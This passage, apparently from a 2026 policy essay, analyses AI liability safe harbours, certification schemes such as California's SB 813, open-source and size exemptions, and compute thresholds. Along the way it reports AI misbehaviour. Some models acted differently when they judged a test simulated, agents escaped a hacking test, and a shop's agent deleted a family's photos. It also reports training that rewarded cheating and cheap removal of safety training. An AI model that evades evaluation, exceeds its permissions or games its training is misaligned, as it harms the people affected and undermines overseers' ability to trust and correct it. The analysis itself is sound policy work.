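If the law grants full immunity, the patients have no claim, and the judge should dismiss the case before either side spends much on experts. An affirmative defence takes longer because the maker has to raise it and prove that it followed the list, but the maker then wins even if the patients can show that a careful company would have done more. Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes at first that the maker was careful, but the patients can still win by proving that it was not. Their proof might be an email in which an engineer warned about the flaw and a manager told her to ignore it.

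A presumption of reasonable care protects a developer less than it appears to, because the claimant in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption matters only if courts demand unusually strong evidence to overturn it, or if it stops a jury from inferring carelessness from the accident itself. Under strict liability it would not help, because the developer is liable however careful it was.

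Legislators can also mix these forms. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, describe graduated protection, which is stronger when a company takes steps that inspire more confidence in its product. They also point to the SAFETY Act, an American law that gives certified anti-terrorism products a presumption of immunity from lawsuits after a terrorist attack.

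Several American states have created safe harbours for businesses that suffer data breaches, starting with Ohio in 2018. Under Ohio's law, a business that keeps a written security programme in line with a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has an affirmative defence if people sue it in tort for failing to protect their data. Utah and Iowa later adopted similar defences. Connecticut's law protects a compliant business only from punitive damages, and Texas's does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. These laws protect the company that held the data, such as a hospital, but not the maker of the software through which it leaked.

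The statutes alone do not show how much protection a defendant gets in practice. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most American tort cases end in dismissal or settlement and very few reach trial. A good security programme may therefore reduce what a company pays to settle, even if no judge rules on the defence.

### A shield and a sword for software

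Dempsey would combine a safe harbour with his floor of known flaws. A maker that ships a hard-coded password would be liable however good its procedures were. But some flaws appear only in rare conditions, such as when two updates arrive in the same thousandth of a second. It is hard to tell from such a flaw alone whether the maker was careless, so Dempsey would let the maker limit its liability by showing that it had followed a sound development process.

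*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) proposes two rules. The "sword" would make a developer automatically liable for any practice on a list of the worst, such as a fixed administrator password that customers cannot change. The "shield" would make a developer automatically immune if it follows listed best practices. Ordinary negligence law would govern everything in between.

The safe harbour would cover only the parts of a product that comply. A maker that encrypts customer data with an approved method could not be sued over the encryption, but it could still be sued over a carelessly built password-reset page. The list of approved practices would include procedures, such as a system for handling bug reports, and specific technical requirements, such as checking the length of user input.

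Bambauer and Teplinsky would have CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, revise both lists every year and add to the list of worst practices at any time in an emergency. The shield would apply immediately to software of any age. The sword would take effect after three years, about half the life of a typical program, to give companies time to repair old code. Developers could at first choose how to show compliance, from certifying themselves to hiring an outside inspector. Government auditors could take over if these methods proved unreliable.

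The main danger is that companies will do only what the list of best practices requires, since immunity leaves them little reason to spend more on safety. To counter this, Bambauer and Teplinsky propose demanding requirements and subsidies for companies that exceed them. In their later article, they add that large companies might lobby for expensive requirements that do little for security, because the expense would keep smaller rivals out of the market.

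### What a shield does to incentives

Suppose a developer has followed an approved checklist, and its model still causes $10 million of expected harm a year. A further step not on the checklist would cost $3 million and prevent $5 million of that harm, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the step | Expected cost with the step |
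|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 million | $8 million |
| Immunity | Nothing | $3 million |
| Presumption, 50% chance of being held liable | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Presumption, 70% chance of being held liable | $7 million | $6.5 million |

The step costs the developer $3 million and avoids $5 million in damages under full liability, a net saving of $2 million. Under immunity, the developer would spend the $3 million and save nothing. Under a presumption, the step saves it *p* × $5 million in damages, where *p* is the chance that a court holds the developer liable for the harm. That exceeds the cost only if *p* is more than 60%.

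The 60% figure assumes that taking the step does not change the developer's chances in court. It probably would, since a claimant trying to overturn the presumption would point to the missing step. If taking the step guaranteed that the developer would win, spending $3 million on it would be worthwhile once the chance of otherwise paying $10 million exceeded 30%. A presumption therefore preserves more of the incentive to take precautions that a claimant can identify, such as switching on a monitor, than precautions that only the developer's own researchers know about.

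These figures make immunity look worse than it sometimes is, because they compare it with a system in which every victim can recover. Suppose victims can rarely trace their losses to the model, so the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm. Without the checklist, the model would cause $30 million of harm, and the developer would pay $3 million. The checklist costs $2.5 million and cuts the harm to $10 million, of which the developer would pay $1 million. Following it would cost the developer $3.5 million in total, so a developer that cared only about profit would not follow it. If the checklist also brought immunity, the total would fall to $2.5 million, and the developer would follow it.

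In that situation the shield prevents $20 million of harm, and victims give up only the $3 million they would have recovered. It also does not discourage the further $3 million step, because liability is so weak that the step would have saved the developer only $500,000 in damages. The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest where lawsuits work badly, as they may for many victims of AI models. The pensioners in case B, for example, cannot tell whether a model wrote the fraudulent emails.

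All of this assumes that the checklist really does cut the harm by two-thirds. For a list of practices to deserve legal protection, four things have to be true:

- Experts know of practices that reduce harm.
- An outsider can check whether a company follows them.
- The practices keep working as the technology changes.
- The risk that remains is acceptable, including to the people who would bear it.

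### Practices that reduce harm

The evidence is imperfect even for software. Bambauer and Teplinsky acknowledge that engineers have only rough measures of code quality, such as defects per line, and little good data on which practices improve it or by how much. But there is wide agreement that developers should encrypt sensitive data and avoid programming languages that make memory errors easy. Bambauer and Teplinsky reasonably conclude that legislators can reward such practices without waiting for perfect measurements.

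For frontier models, there is similar agreement about some precautions around the model. Nobody disputes that cutting a hacking test off from the internet makes the model less likely to attack a real company. A safe harbour could list that precaution and the checks on file access that would have prevented the theft of conversations in case A.

There is much less agreement about how to train a model to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several methods on older Claude models at Anthropic. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The more obvious method, training the model directly on cases like those in the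 test, improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

This last result should worry anyone drafting a checklist, because an obvious rule would be to train a model against known kinds of misbehaviour and confirm on a standard test that they have become rare. A developer could follow that rule, score very well and become immune from lawsuits, while its model remained about as likely to misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover. A rule that rewarded the more successful methods would be better, but a few experiments on one company's older models are weak grounds for taking away people's right to sue.

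In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters most for case C, because the shop's agent will meet situations that its developer never thought to include in training. A legislator could list "train the model to respect other people's property" as an approved practice today, but nobody could say how much that training would protect the florist.

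### Checking compliance

Bambauer and Teplinsky consider outside testing the most effective way to check whether a software company qualifies for the safe harbour, though probably also the most expensive. An auditor can inspect the code to see whether it encrypts the data, but it is harder to ensure that the auditor is independent of the company that pays it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They complained that auditors had no common standards, no established rules of professional conduct and too few resources. The groups were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so they had reason to emphasise the problems. But if auditors cannot reliably tell which developers are careful, an auditor's certificate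 is a poor reason to block a lawsuit.

Legislators have begun to create the missing auditing profession. According to the same committee analysis, Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors every year. The bill requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, and the auditors report on whether it has substantially complied. A company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, licensed auditors would check a developer twice a year and would also assess whether its framework was adequate.

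Even a skilled and independent auditor would find some practices easier to check than others. An auditor can tell from network records whether a test had internet access. A model's good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence, since a model may act differently if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, as some Claude models did in Anthropic's exercises. A safe harbour for keeping tests isolated could therefore rest on fairly solid evidence, but one for producing a well-behaved model could not.

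### Keeping the list current

Software changes slowly enough for an annual revision to be useful. Programs typically last six to eight years, and an instruction to encrypt passwords will still be good advice after a new version comes out. Ohio's data-breach law gives businesses a year to adapt to a revised security framework.

Ball observes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. He also points out that some legal definitions of a frontier model, written before companies began to train models to reason at length, would not have covered the first reasoning models. He would therefore have regulators assess a company's general practices instead of certifying each model. Developers would then not need a new certificate for every update, but the approved practices can also go out of date.

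In July 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute's standard practice was to leave internet access on during hacking exercises, which had been reasonable for weaker models. If officials had drawn up a list of approved practices for such tests a year earlier, they might well have included this one. A developer that followed the list in July could have claimed immunity for an attack on a real open-source project.

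An outdated list of worst practices does much less damage than an outdated list of best practices. If the list of worst practices omits open internet access, a victim can still argue that leaving it on was careless, but an outdated list of best practices prevents that argument. Bambauer and Teplinsky's proposed sword, which uses a list of worst practices against developers, therefore suits frontier AI better than the shield, which protects developers who follow best practices. After the July incidents, officials with emergency powers could have added unnecessary internet access to the list of worst practices within days.

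### The risk left over

No list of practices eliminates risk, so a safe harbour always leaves some victims without compensation. This can be a tolerable bargain for ordinary software, because many of the victims are customers, who can make backups, install updates and buy insurance, and who may pay less for the software. The florist and Hugging Face made no such bargain, so full immunity would take away their claims without giving them anything in return.

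One way to improve the bargain is to compensate people without a lawsuit. The United States largely shields vaccine makers from claims, but it also runs a programme that pays people injured by vaccines. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of the money in that programme, compared with roughly half of what courts award in tort cases, where much of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. An AI safe harbour paired with a similar fund would be easier to defend, because the florist would still be compensated even though she could not sue.

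A fund could not make every remaining risk acceptable. A company that cuts its chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster from 2% to 1% has done something valuable, but society may still want it to pay if the disaster happens. In an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball doubted that liability alone does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. He also noted that nobody had good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. If he is right about managers, immunity might not remove much deterrence against a catastrophe. But without such models, no official can say how much risk a certified developer would still impose on others.

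### Ball's bargain

Ball's 2025 proposal tries to avoid some of these problems by limiting what the shield covers. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply.

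Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Negligence law depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and Ball thinks this test has no natural limit for a technology that can help with almost any human activity, good or bad. A developer could then be liable for a large share of the world's wrongdoing. He also worries about unpredictable juries, which have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He notes that expanding liability in the 1980s left some vaccine makers, doctors and day-care centres unable to find insurance.

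The comparison with the telephone works best for a model that merely passes information along, but in case B the model writes the emails. A phone company that supplied fraudsters with persuasive scripts, tailored to each pensioner, would be harder to defend in court. The developer can also make its model refuse some requests, whereas a phone company cannot listen to every call and would alarm its customers if it tried. Ball would answer that the certifiers can require this kind of monitoring and filtering, and that clear requirements would achieve more than occasional lawsuits.

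Ball's shield would not, or at least should not, cover the other three cases. Neither the thief in case A nor the shop in case C is a customer misusing the model. On case D, Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people online, the company could and likely should face liability. The following year OpenAI's agents did escape from a test, though not to defraud anyone.

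The remaining difficulty is that certifiers compete for customers. Ball wants several of them so that they can try different methods, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But if two certifiers offer the same legal protection, a developer has a reason to prefer the one with the easier test. Credit-rating agencies faced the same temptation to relax their standards to win customers before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

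### California's shrinking shield

California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this idea. It was sponsored by Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had an affirmative defence to everything except intentional misconduct. Unlike Ball's shield, this defence would have covered harm from an agent's misbehaviour as well as from its misuse.

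The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the defence an "immunity shield" and argued that immunity relieves a company of the need to act carefully and makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for. It also criticised the certification scheme, under which each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry and the attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan. Fathom, which was asking for the law, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify, including itself, so the law might have brought it business.

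The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's authority after a certified model caused significant harm. But this would have protected only people injured later, because the defence depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability law, both opposed the bill. By May 2025, legislators had replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). They later dropped the presumption too, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

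The governor signed what was left of the bill on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one. Those that do may pay market rates but cannot tie the payment to the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

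This gives a developer far less protection than Fathom first wanted, but it is probably about right given current knowledge. A court can give considerable weight to a thorough audit of test isolation and less to a high score on an alignment test. A claimant can show that the auditor missed something, or that the accepted practice had become dangerous by the time of the accident. But the developer loses the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive, and may decide an audit is not worth the cost.

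### Proposals elsewhere

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and explain its known limitations. The theory is that a doctor who knows a model sometimes suggests the wrong dose is well placed to check the dose.

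That sensibly applies the least-cost-avoider principle, but it helps little with misbehaviour. The bill rewards a developer for describing its product's weaknesses, but not for fixing them. A doctor can check a suggested dose before giving it to a patient, but she cannot check an agent's actions if it deletes the records while she is asleep. The bill would not affect the florist's claim, because shopkeeping is not a learned profession.

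OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about how far protection should go. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that they were backing opposing bills on responsibility for catastrophes caused by AI. OpenAI's preferred bill would have limited developers' liability. Both companies later supported SB 315, the Illinois audit bill.

Ball's earlier essay gives developers the most practical reason to accept a compromise. Courts can extend liability to AI without a vote in a legislature, as they did for manufactured goods in the twentieth century, so a developer that opposes every liability bill could end up with the worst result. He considered a safe harbour for companies that meet industry best practices, and liked that a start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and risk being held liable in court. He also saw a weakness for developers,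 because courts tend to erode such protections over time.

### The refusal in Washington

The Trump administration relies on existing liability law as its main safeguard, so it has reason to resist exemptions. On 15 September 2026, a member of the House Financial Services Committee asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and that the government should not give them "a blank check on liability". He urged members of both houses not to consider the exemption (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

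Bessent repeated the point on CNBC the following week, arguing that companies cannot warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over the liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face and that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted. His remarks state the administration's position and do not bind Congress.

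Bessent may have been refusing more than some of the companies had requested. Days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together. According to Bracken, his plan included asking the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. That sounds like an antitrust waiver, since competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. An antitrust waiver would not stop anyone from suing over harm done by a model. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is a better example of what Bessent was criticising.

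His main argument is still good. A developer that believes its product might cause a catastrophe knows something the public doesn't, and asking to be excused from liability for it is a strange response to that knowledge. But refusing an exemption preserves only the liability that already exists. Weil warned in a Bloomberg interview, reported by Stanciuc, that current law may leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. If he is right, developers already have a partial shield without having to do anything in return.

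The administration may also let the industry write its own standards. It set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, to carry out an agreement with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that under the plan the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Without a safe harbour, a court could treat that organisation's standards as useful evidence of what careful companies do. If Congress later granted immunity to companies that met those standards, the developers would in effect set the terms of their own immunity.

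Pressure for liability shields also continues in neighbouring industries. In November 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, criticised a Senate proposal, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects that the bill would limit both major technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against them. It argues that the timing is especially bad because AI systems are finding weaknesses in old communications networks at an alarming rate.

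When attackers' methods change every few months, a company can comply fully with last year's instructions and still be easy to break into. The bill's shield would then block its customers' lawsuits, and if the states had also lost their power to act, only federal officials could make the company do better. A supporter of the bill could reply that companies most need clear instructions when threats change quickly, and that a shield gives them a reason to follow those instructions promptly. That would be persuasive if officials could keep the instructions up to date.

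## Exemptions for open-source and smaller developers

Unlike a safe harbour, which protects companies that follow approved practices, an exemption protects people because of who they are or how they supply their software, and usually requires little in return. Software reformers have exempted open-source developers and, more sparingly, small companies. An open-weight model looks like a natural candidate for the open-source exemption because it too is usually free to download and modify.

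### Why the reforms spare open-source authors

In December 2021, security teams around the world rushed to fix a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. The flaw let attackers take over many of the products that contained Log4j. Volunteers maintained the program, largely in their spare time, and most of the companies that relied on it had never paid them. If those companies could have sued, the claims would have ruined the volunteers, and few people would have offered to maintain similar programs.

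The volunteers also had no say in where their code was used. Anyone could copy it into a children's game or a hospital system without telling them. A company that builds Log4j into a product knows what the product is for and can read, repair, or replace the code. The company is therefore the least-cost avoider, and it is also the one earning money.

These reasons are weaker when open-source software comes from a business. Large companies pay many of the programmers who write it, and some give a program away to sell support for it. Legislators needed a rule to distinguish noncommercial open-source software from commercial open-source software, and the EU wrote two such rules.

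### The European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". According to the preamble, supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or asks for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Supply by a non-profit organisation normally does not count as commercial. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product and the software injures someone, the injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not the software's developer.

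The Cyber Resilience Act took longer to settle. OpenForum Europe (2023), a think tank that promotes open technology, recalled fears that the 2022 draft would expose anyone who published code to obligations and fines. The final Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), exempts open-source software unless its maker monetises it. A maker can do that by charging for the program, charging more than cost for support, or using the program as a platform for selling other services. Who financed the work does not affect the exemption. The Commission has since issued an 80-page guide to the Act, and Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* lists paid enterprise editions among its examples of commercial activity.

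The Act places open-source stewards between volunteers and manufacturers. Stewards are organisations, many of them foundations, that support but do not sell open-source software meant for commercial use. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces their duties. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must show it to the authorities if they give a reason for asking. It must cooperate with them to reduce risks. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. Under the article on penalties, also on Springlex, authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking any of these rules.

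The manufacturer that uses the free component must do most of the security work. It has to check the component before building it in, for instance by looking at its history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running tests. If it finds a flaw, it must fix it, tell the component's maintainers and, where appropriate, give them the fix. This arrangement is sensible because the company that profits from the component does the repair, and the component's other users benefit too.

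### Is the developer a volunteer?

The developers of the most capable open-weight models are mostly large businesses. Alibaba, which releases the Qwen models, can afford lawyers and insurance. A university laboratory that publishes a small model has a much better claim to be treated like the maintainers of Log4j.

Businesses that release free models also expect something in return. In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China described developers that bear heavy losses with help from state funds while their models spread abroad. They found that the terms are now changing, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

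The directive is less clear about free models from for-profit companies. The company would first have to show that its model is open-source software, which the directive describes as software whose source code, the version programmers write and read, is openly shared. Developers of open-weight models share the parameters but often withhold the training data and training code. A court could reasonably decide that this is closer to giving away a finished program than to sharing its source.

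The company would then have to show that the release was not commercial. Charging nothing is not enough, because the directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", including products handed out in a sponsorship campaign. A company that gives away a model and also sells access to it on its own servers would probably fail this test. The outcome is harder to predict for a phone maker that publishes a model, sells nothing connected with it and hopes to attract engineers.

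Whether a model was released commercially can determine who pays for the harm it causes. Recovering the family's photographs after the shop's agent deleted them cost €9,000. If the small firm that built the agent is bankrupt, the family can claim from the model's developer if the model was commercial. If the model was a non-commercial open-source release, the family pays for the recovery itself, even though the agent did the same thing.

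### Can a deployer find and repair the fault?

The small firm cannot check an open-weight model as carefully as it could check Log4j. It has all the parameters, but nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading them, as a programmer can find a missing check by reading code. No public database lists each model's known tendencies. The firm can run tests, but if the model misbehaves in one task out of 5,000, a thousand test tasks will miss the problem about 82% of the time. The firm would need to run roughly 15,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The House committees also warned that the Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

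If the firm finds the tendency, it can retrain the model, since it has the weights. But retraining has had uneven results even at Anthropic, which has the full training records, and a small firm is unlikely to do better.

The firm can control what the agent can do. It can require permission before the agent deletes a file, or deny it access to other people's programs. That is a good reason to hold the firm responsible when it leaves such controls out, but it doesn't excuse the developer for the tendency itself, because only the developer could have prevented it.

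### Can anyone recall the model?

Open-source developers cannot recall their software either. They publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. This works fairly well because most users are themselves at risk from the flaw and want the correction.

A fraudster who uses an open-weight model to write emails to pensioners does not want the corrected version, and he can keep the old one or remove its refusals himself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own retraining service, so hosted models have this weakness too. But OpenAI can watch for such attempts and close the customer's account, while nobody is watching a model on the fraudster's own computer.

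Software reformers treat an author's lack of control over later use as a reason for leniency. When a model is dangerous, that lack of control is a better reason to require care before release, because the developer can't take precautions afterward. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes follows this reasoning. It would make a developer that releases a frontier model's weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model causes, even if other people have modified it. Deployers, distributors and universities would be exempt, and the developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers.

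The word "foreseeable" would give developers little protection here, because everyone in the field expects somebody to remove the safeguards. A company with assets to lose would probably stop releasing the weights of its strongest models. The bill's supporters might welcome that, but it would be a loss if open models are as valuable as their defenders believe.

### The case for an exemption

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can examine the model. A researcher with the weights can test it without the developer's permission and publish results that others can check. Open weights would also help claimants. The florist's expert could rerun the agent without asking the developer, if the shop had kept its logs.

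Open models also restrain the few companies that dominate the market. A customer who dislikes a hosted developer's prices or terms can download an alternative and run it for as long as it likes. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, emphasises countries that cannot train frontier models. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. A hospital elsewhere can download a small model, run it on an ordinary server and keep its patients' records in the country. Gomes argues that if governments restrict such models without offering a monitored alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that their employers have banned, which are harder to audit.

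These benefits mostly go to people who pay the developer nothing, so strict liability could discourage releases that do more good than harm. This concern supports a negligence standard more than an exemption. A negligence standard would protect a developer that tested its model properly before release, while an exemption would also protect one that had not tested its model at all.

### Liability for commercial distributors

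Gomes would hold commercial distributors (cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell retraining services) responsible in proportion to their role. They earn money from open models, have known addresses and can decline to offer a model that lacks safeguards. Researchers and hobbyists would remain free to share models without charge.

He bases this on the Product Liability Directive, but the directive is less strict with distributors than his account suggests. A distributor is liable only if the injured person asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. But the directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it sells the model under its own brand or substantially modifies it. Hosting free software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply under either European law.

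This more limited rule seems better than a general duty on everyone who hosts models. A cloud company that sells access to thirty models can test them all, but Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If it were responsible for all of them, it would probably remove almost everything by unknown authors, including the university laboratory's models.

Gomes points out that, under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant, and that removing safeguards takes very little computing power. The directive's test does not depend on computing power. If no product safety rule settles the matter, a modification is substantial when it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment had not foreseen.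 That could cover the removal of safeguards, but a careful developer will have predicted the removal in its risk assessment, so the person who did it could argue that the change was foreseen.

Many of the worst cases also involve no commercial distributor. Gomes acknowledges that liability does little about non-commercial misuse, and a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home has no distributor worth suing. In case D, where a model does harm during internal testing, no exemption for open release should apply, because the developer has not yet released the model.

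### The AI Act's exception for dangerous models

Like the two software laws, the EU's AI Act has an open-source exemption. It applies to developers that release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must write for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer that makes large commercial users negotiate separately would probably not qualify.

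The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer then has the same duties as any other, including assessing and reducing serious risks.

| EU law | Whom it spares | Who remains responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Authors who supply open-source software outside a commercial activity | A manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product |
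| Cyber Resilience Act | Authors who do not monetise their software, and stewards in part | A manufacturer that builds the software into its product |
| AI Act | Developers that publish a model openly, from two duties to document it | The developer, with no open-source exemption if the model poses systemic risk |

The AI Act's approach suits frontier models best, because it does not let a company avoid its duties by giving a dangerous model away. Judges could reasonably read the directive the same way, but it contains no exception for systemic risk, and they may not feel free to invent one.

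### Exemptions by size

The usual reason for exempting small companies is that fixed costs take a larger share of their revenue. A $1 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $1 billion and 20% at a start-up that brings in $5 million. This argument is persuasive for audits and paperwork but much less so for compensation, because a florist who loses Valentine's Day sales to a faulty product loses the same amount however small the developer is.

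The EU's Product Liability Directive does not exempt companies based on size. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities cannot fine a small manufacturer for missing the deadline for its first warning about a flaw or incident, but the manufacturer must still report it.

American AI laws exempt far more companies than EU law does. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes its most extensive duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois applies the same revenue threshold to its audit requirement. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill uses the 10^26 threshold but sets no minimum revenue.

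Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion but sold nothing may still have a very capable model. Computing power seemed a better measure because using more of it had generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows in advance how much it plans to use.

That reasoning weakened on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed previously secret data on how Anthropic trains its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) also reports, and some of those models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's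 Shortform*. Another participant noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

If they did, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer in California, but most of its models would not be frontier models. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a catastrophe caused by one of those other models would not trigger strict liability. A new company that learned to train as efficiently could reach the same level without crossing the threshold.

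IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models when used alone, and that it left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. However, he has no access to other companies' training figures. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible.

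Lowering the threshold would help, but not for long. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year, which is below the current threshold. It would fall below a threshold of 10^25 in the third year, so the lower threshold would cover it for two more years.

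Legislators could measure a model's ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies pace their work partly by a model's loss, a score for how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports sharing such figures but notes that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. This gap is serious for liability because OpenAI found that its research model's training had rewarded cheating. Tests of what a finished model can do, such as how well it hacks, are more relevant, though developers would have a stake in the results.

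A duty to publish a safety plan needs a threshold so that companies know beforehand whether it applies to them. A right to compensation does not need one, because by the time anyone sues, the harm has happened and a court can assess its size. The Future of Life Institute's bill already requires at least 100 deaths or damage on a similar scale for a claim. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations kills 100 people, it is hard to see why its developer should be treated differently from the developer of an equally deadly model trained with slightly more.

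### Developers beyond the court's reach

A liability rule also does little if the victim cannot enforce a judgment in the developer's country. An American court normally has jurisdiction over a foreign company only if the company has deliberate ties to the place where the victim sues, and Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments.

Free downloads weaken that connection further. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

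The models are also hard to trace. The committees explained that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommended an AI bill of materials, which would work like a list of ingredients on food packaging. It would help the florist identify the model inside the shop's agent, but not collect money from a developer in Beijing.

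When a product's manufacturer is outside the EU, European law lets an injured person claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A downloaded model may have neither. But a European firm that builds the model into an agent and sells the agent is that agent's manufacturer, so someone with a claim under the directive can sue the firm.

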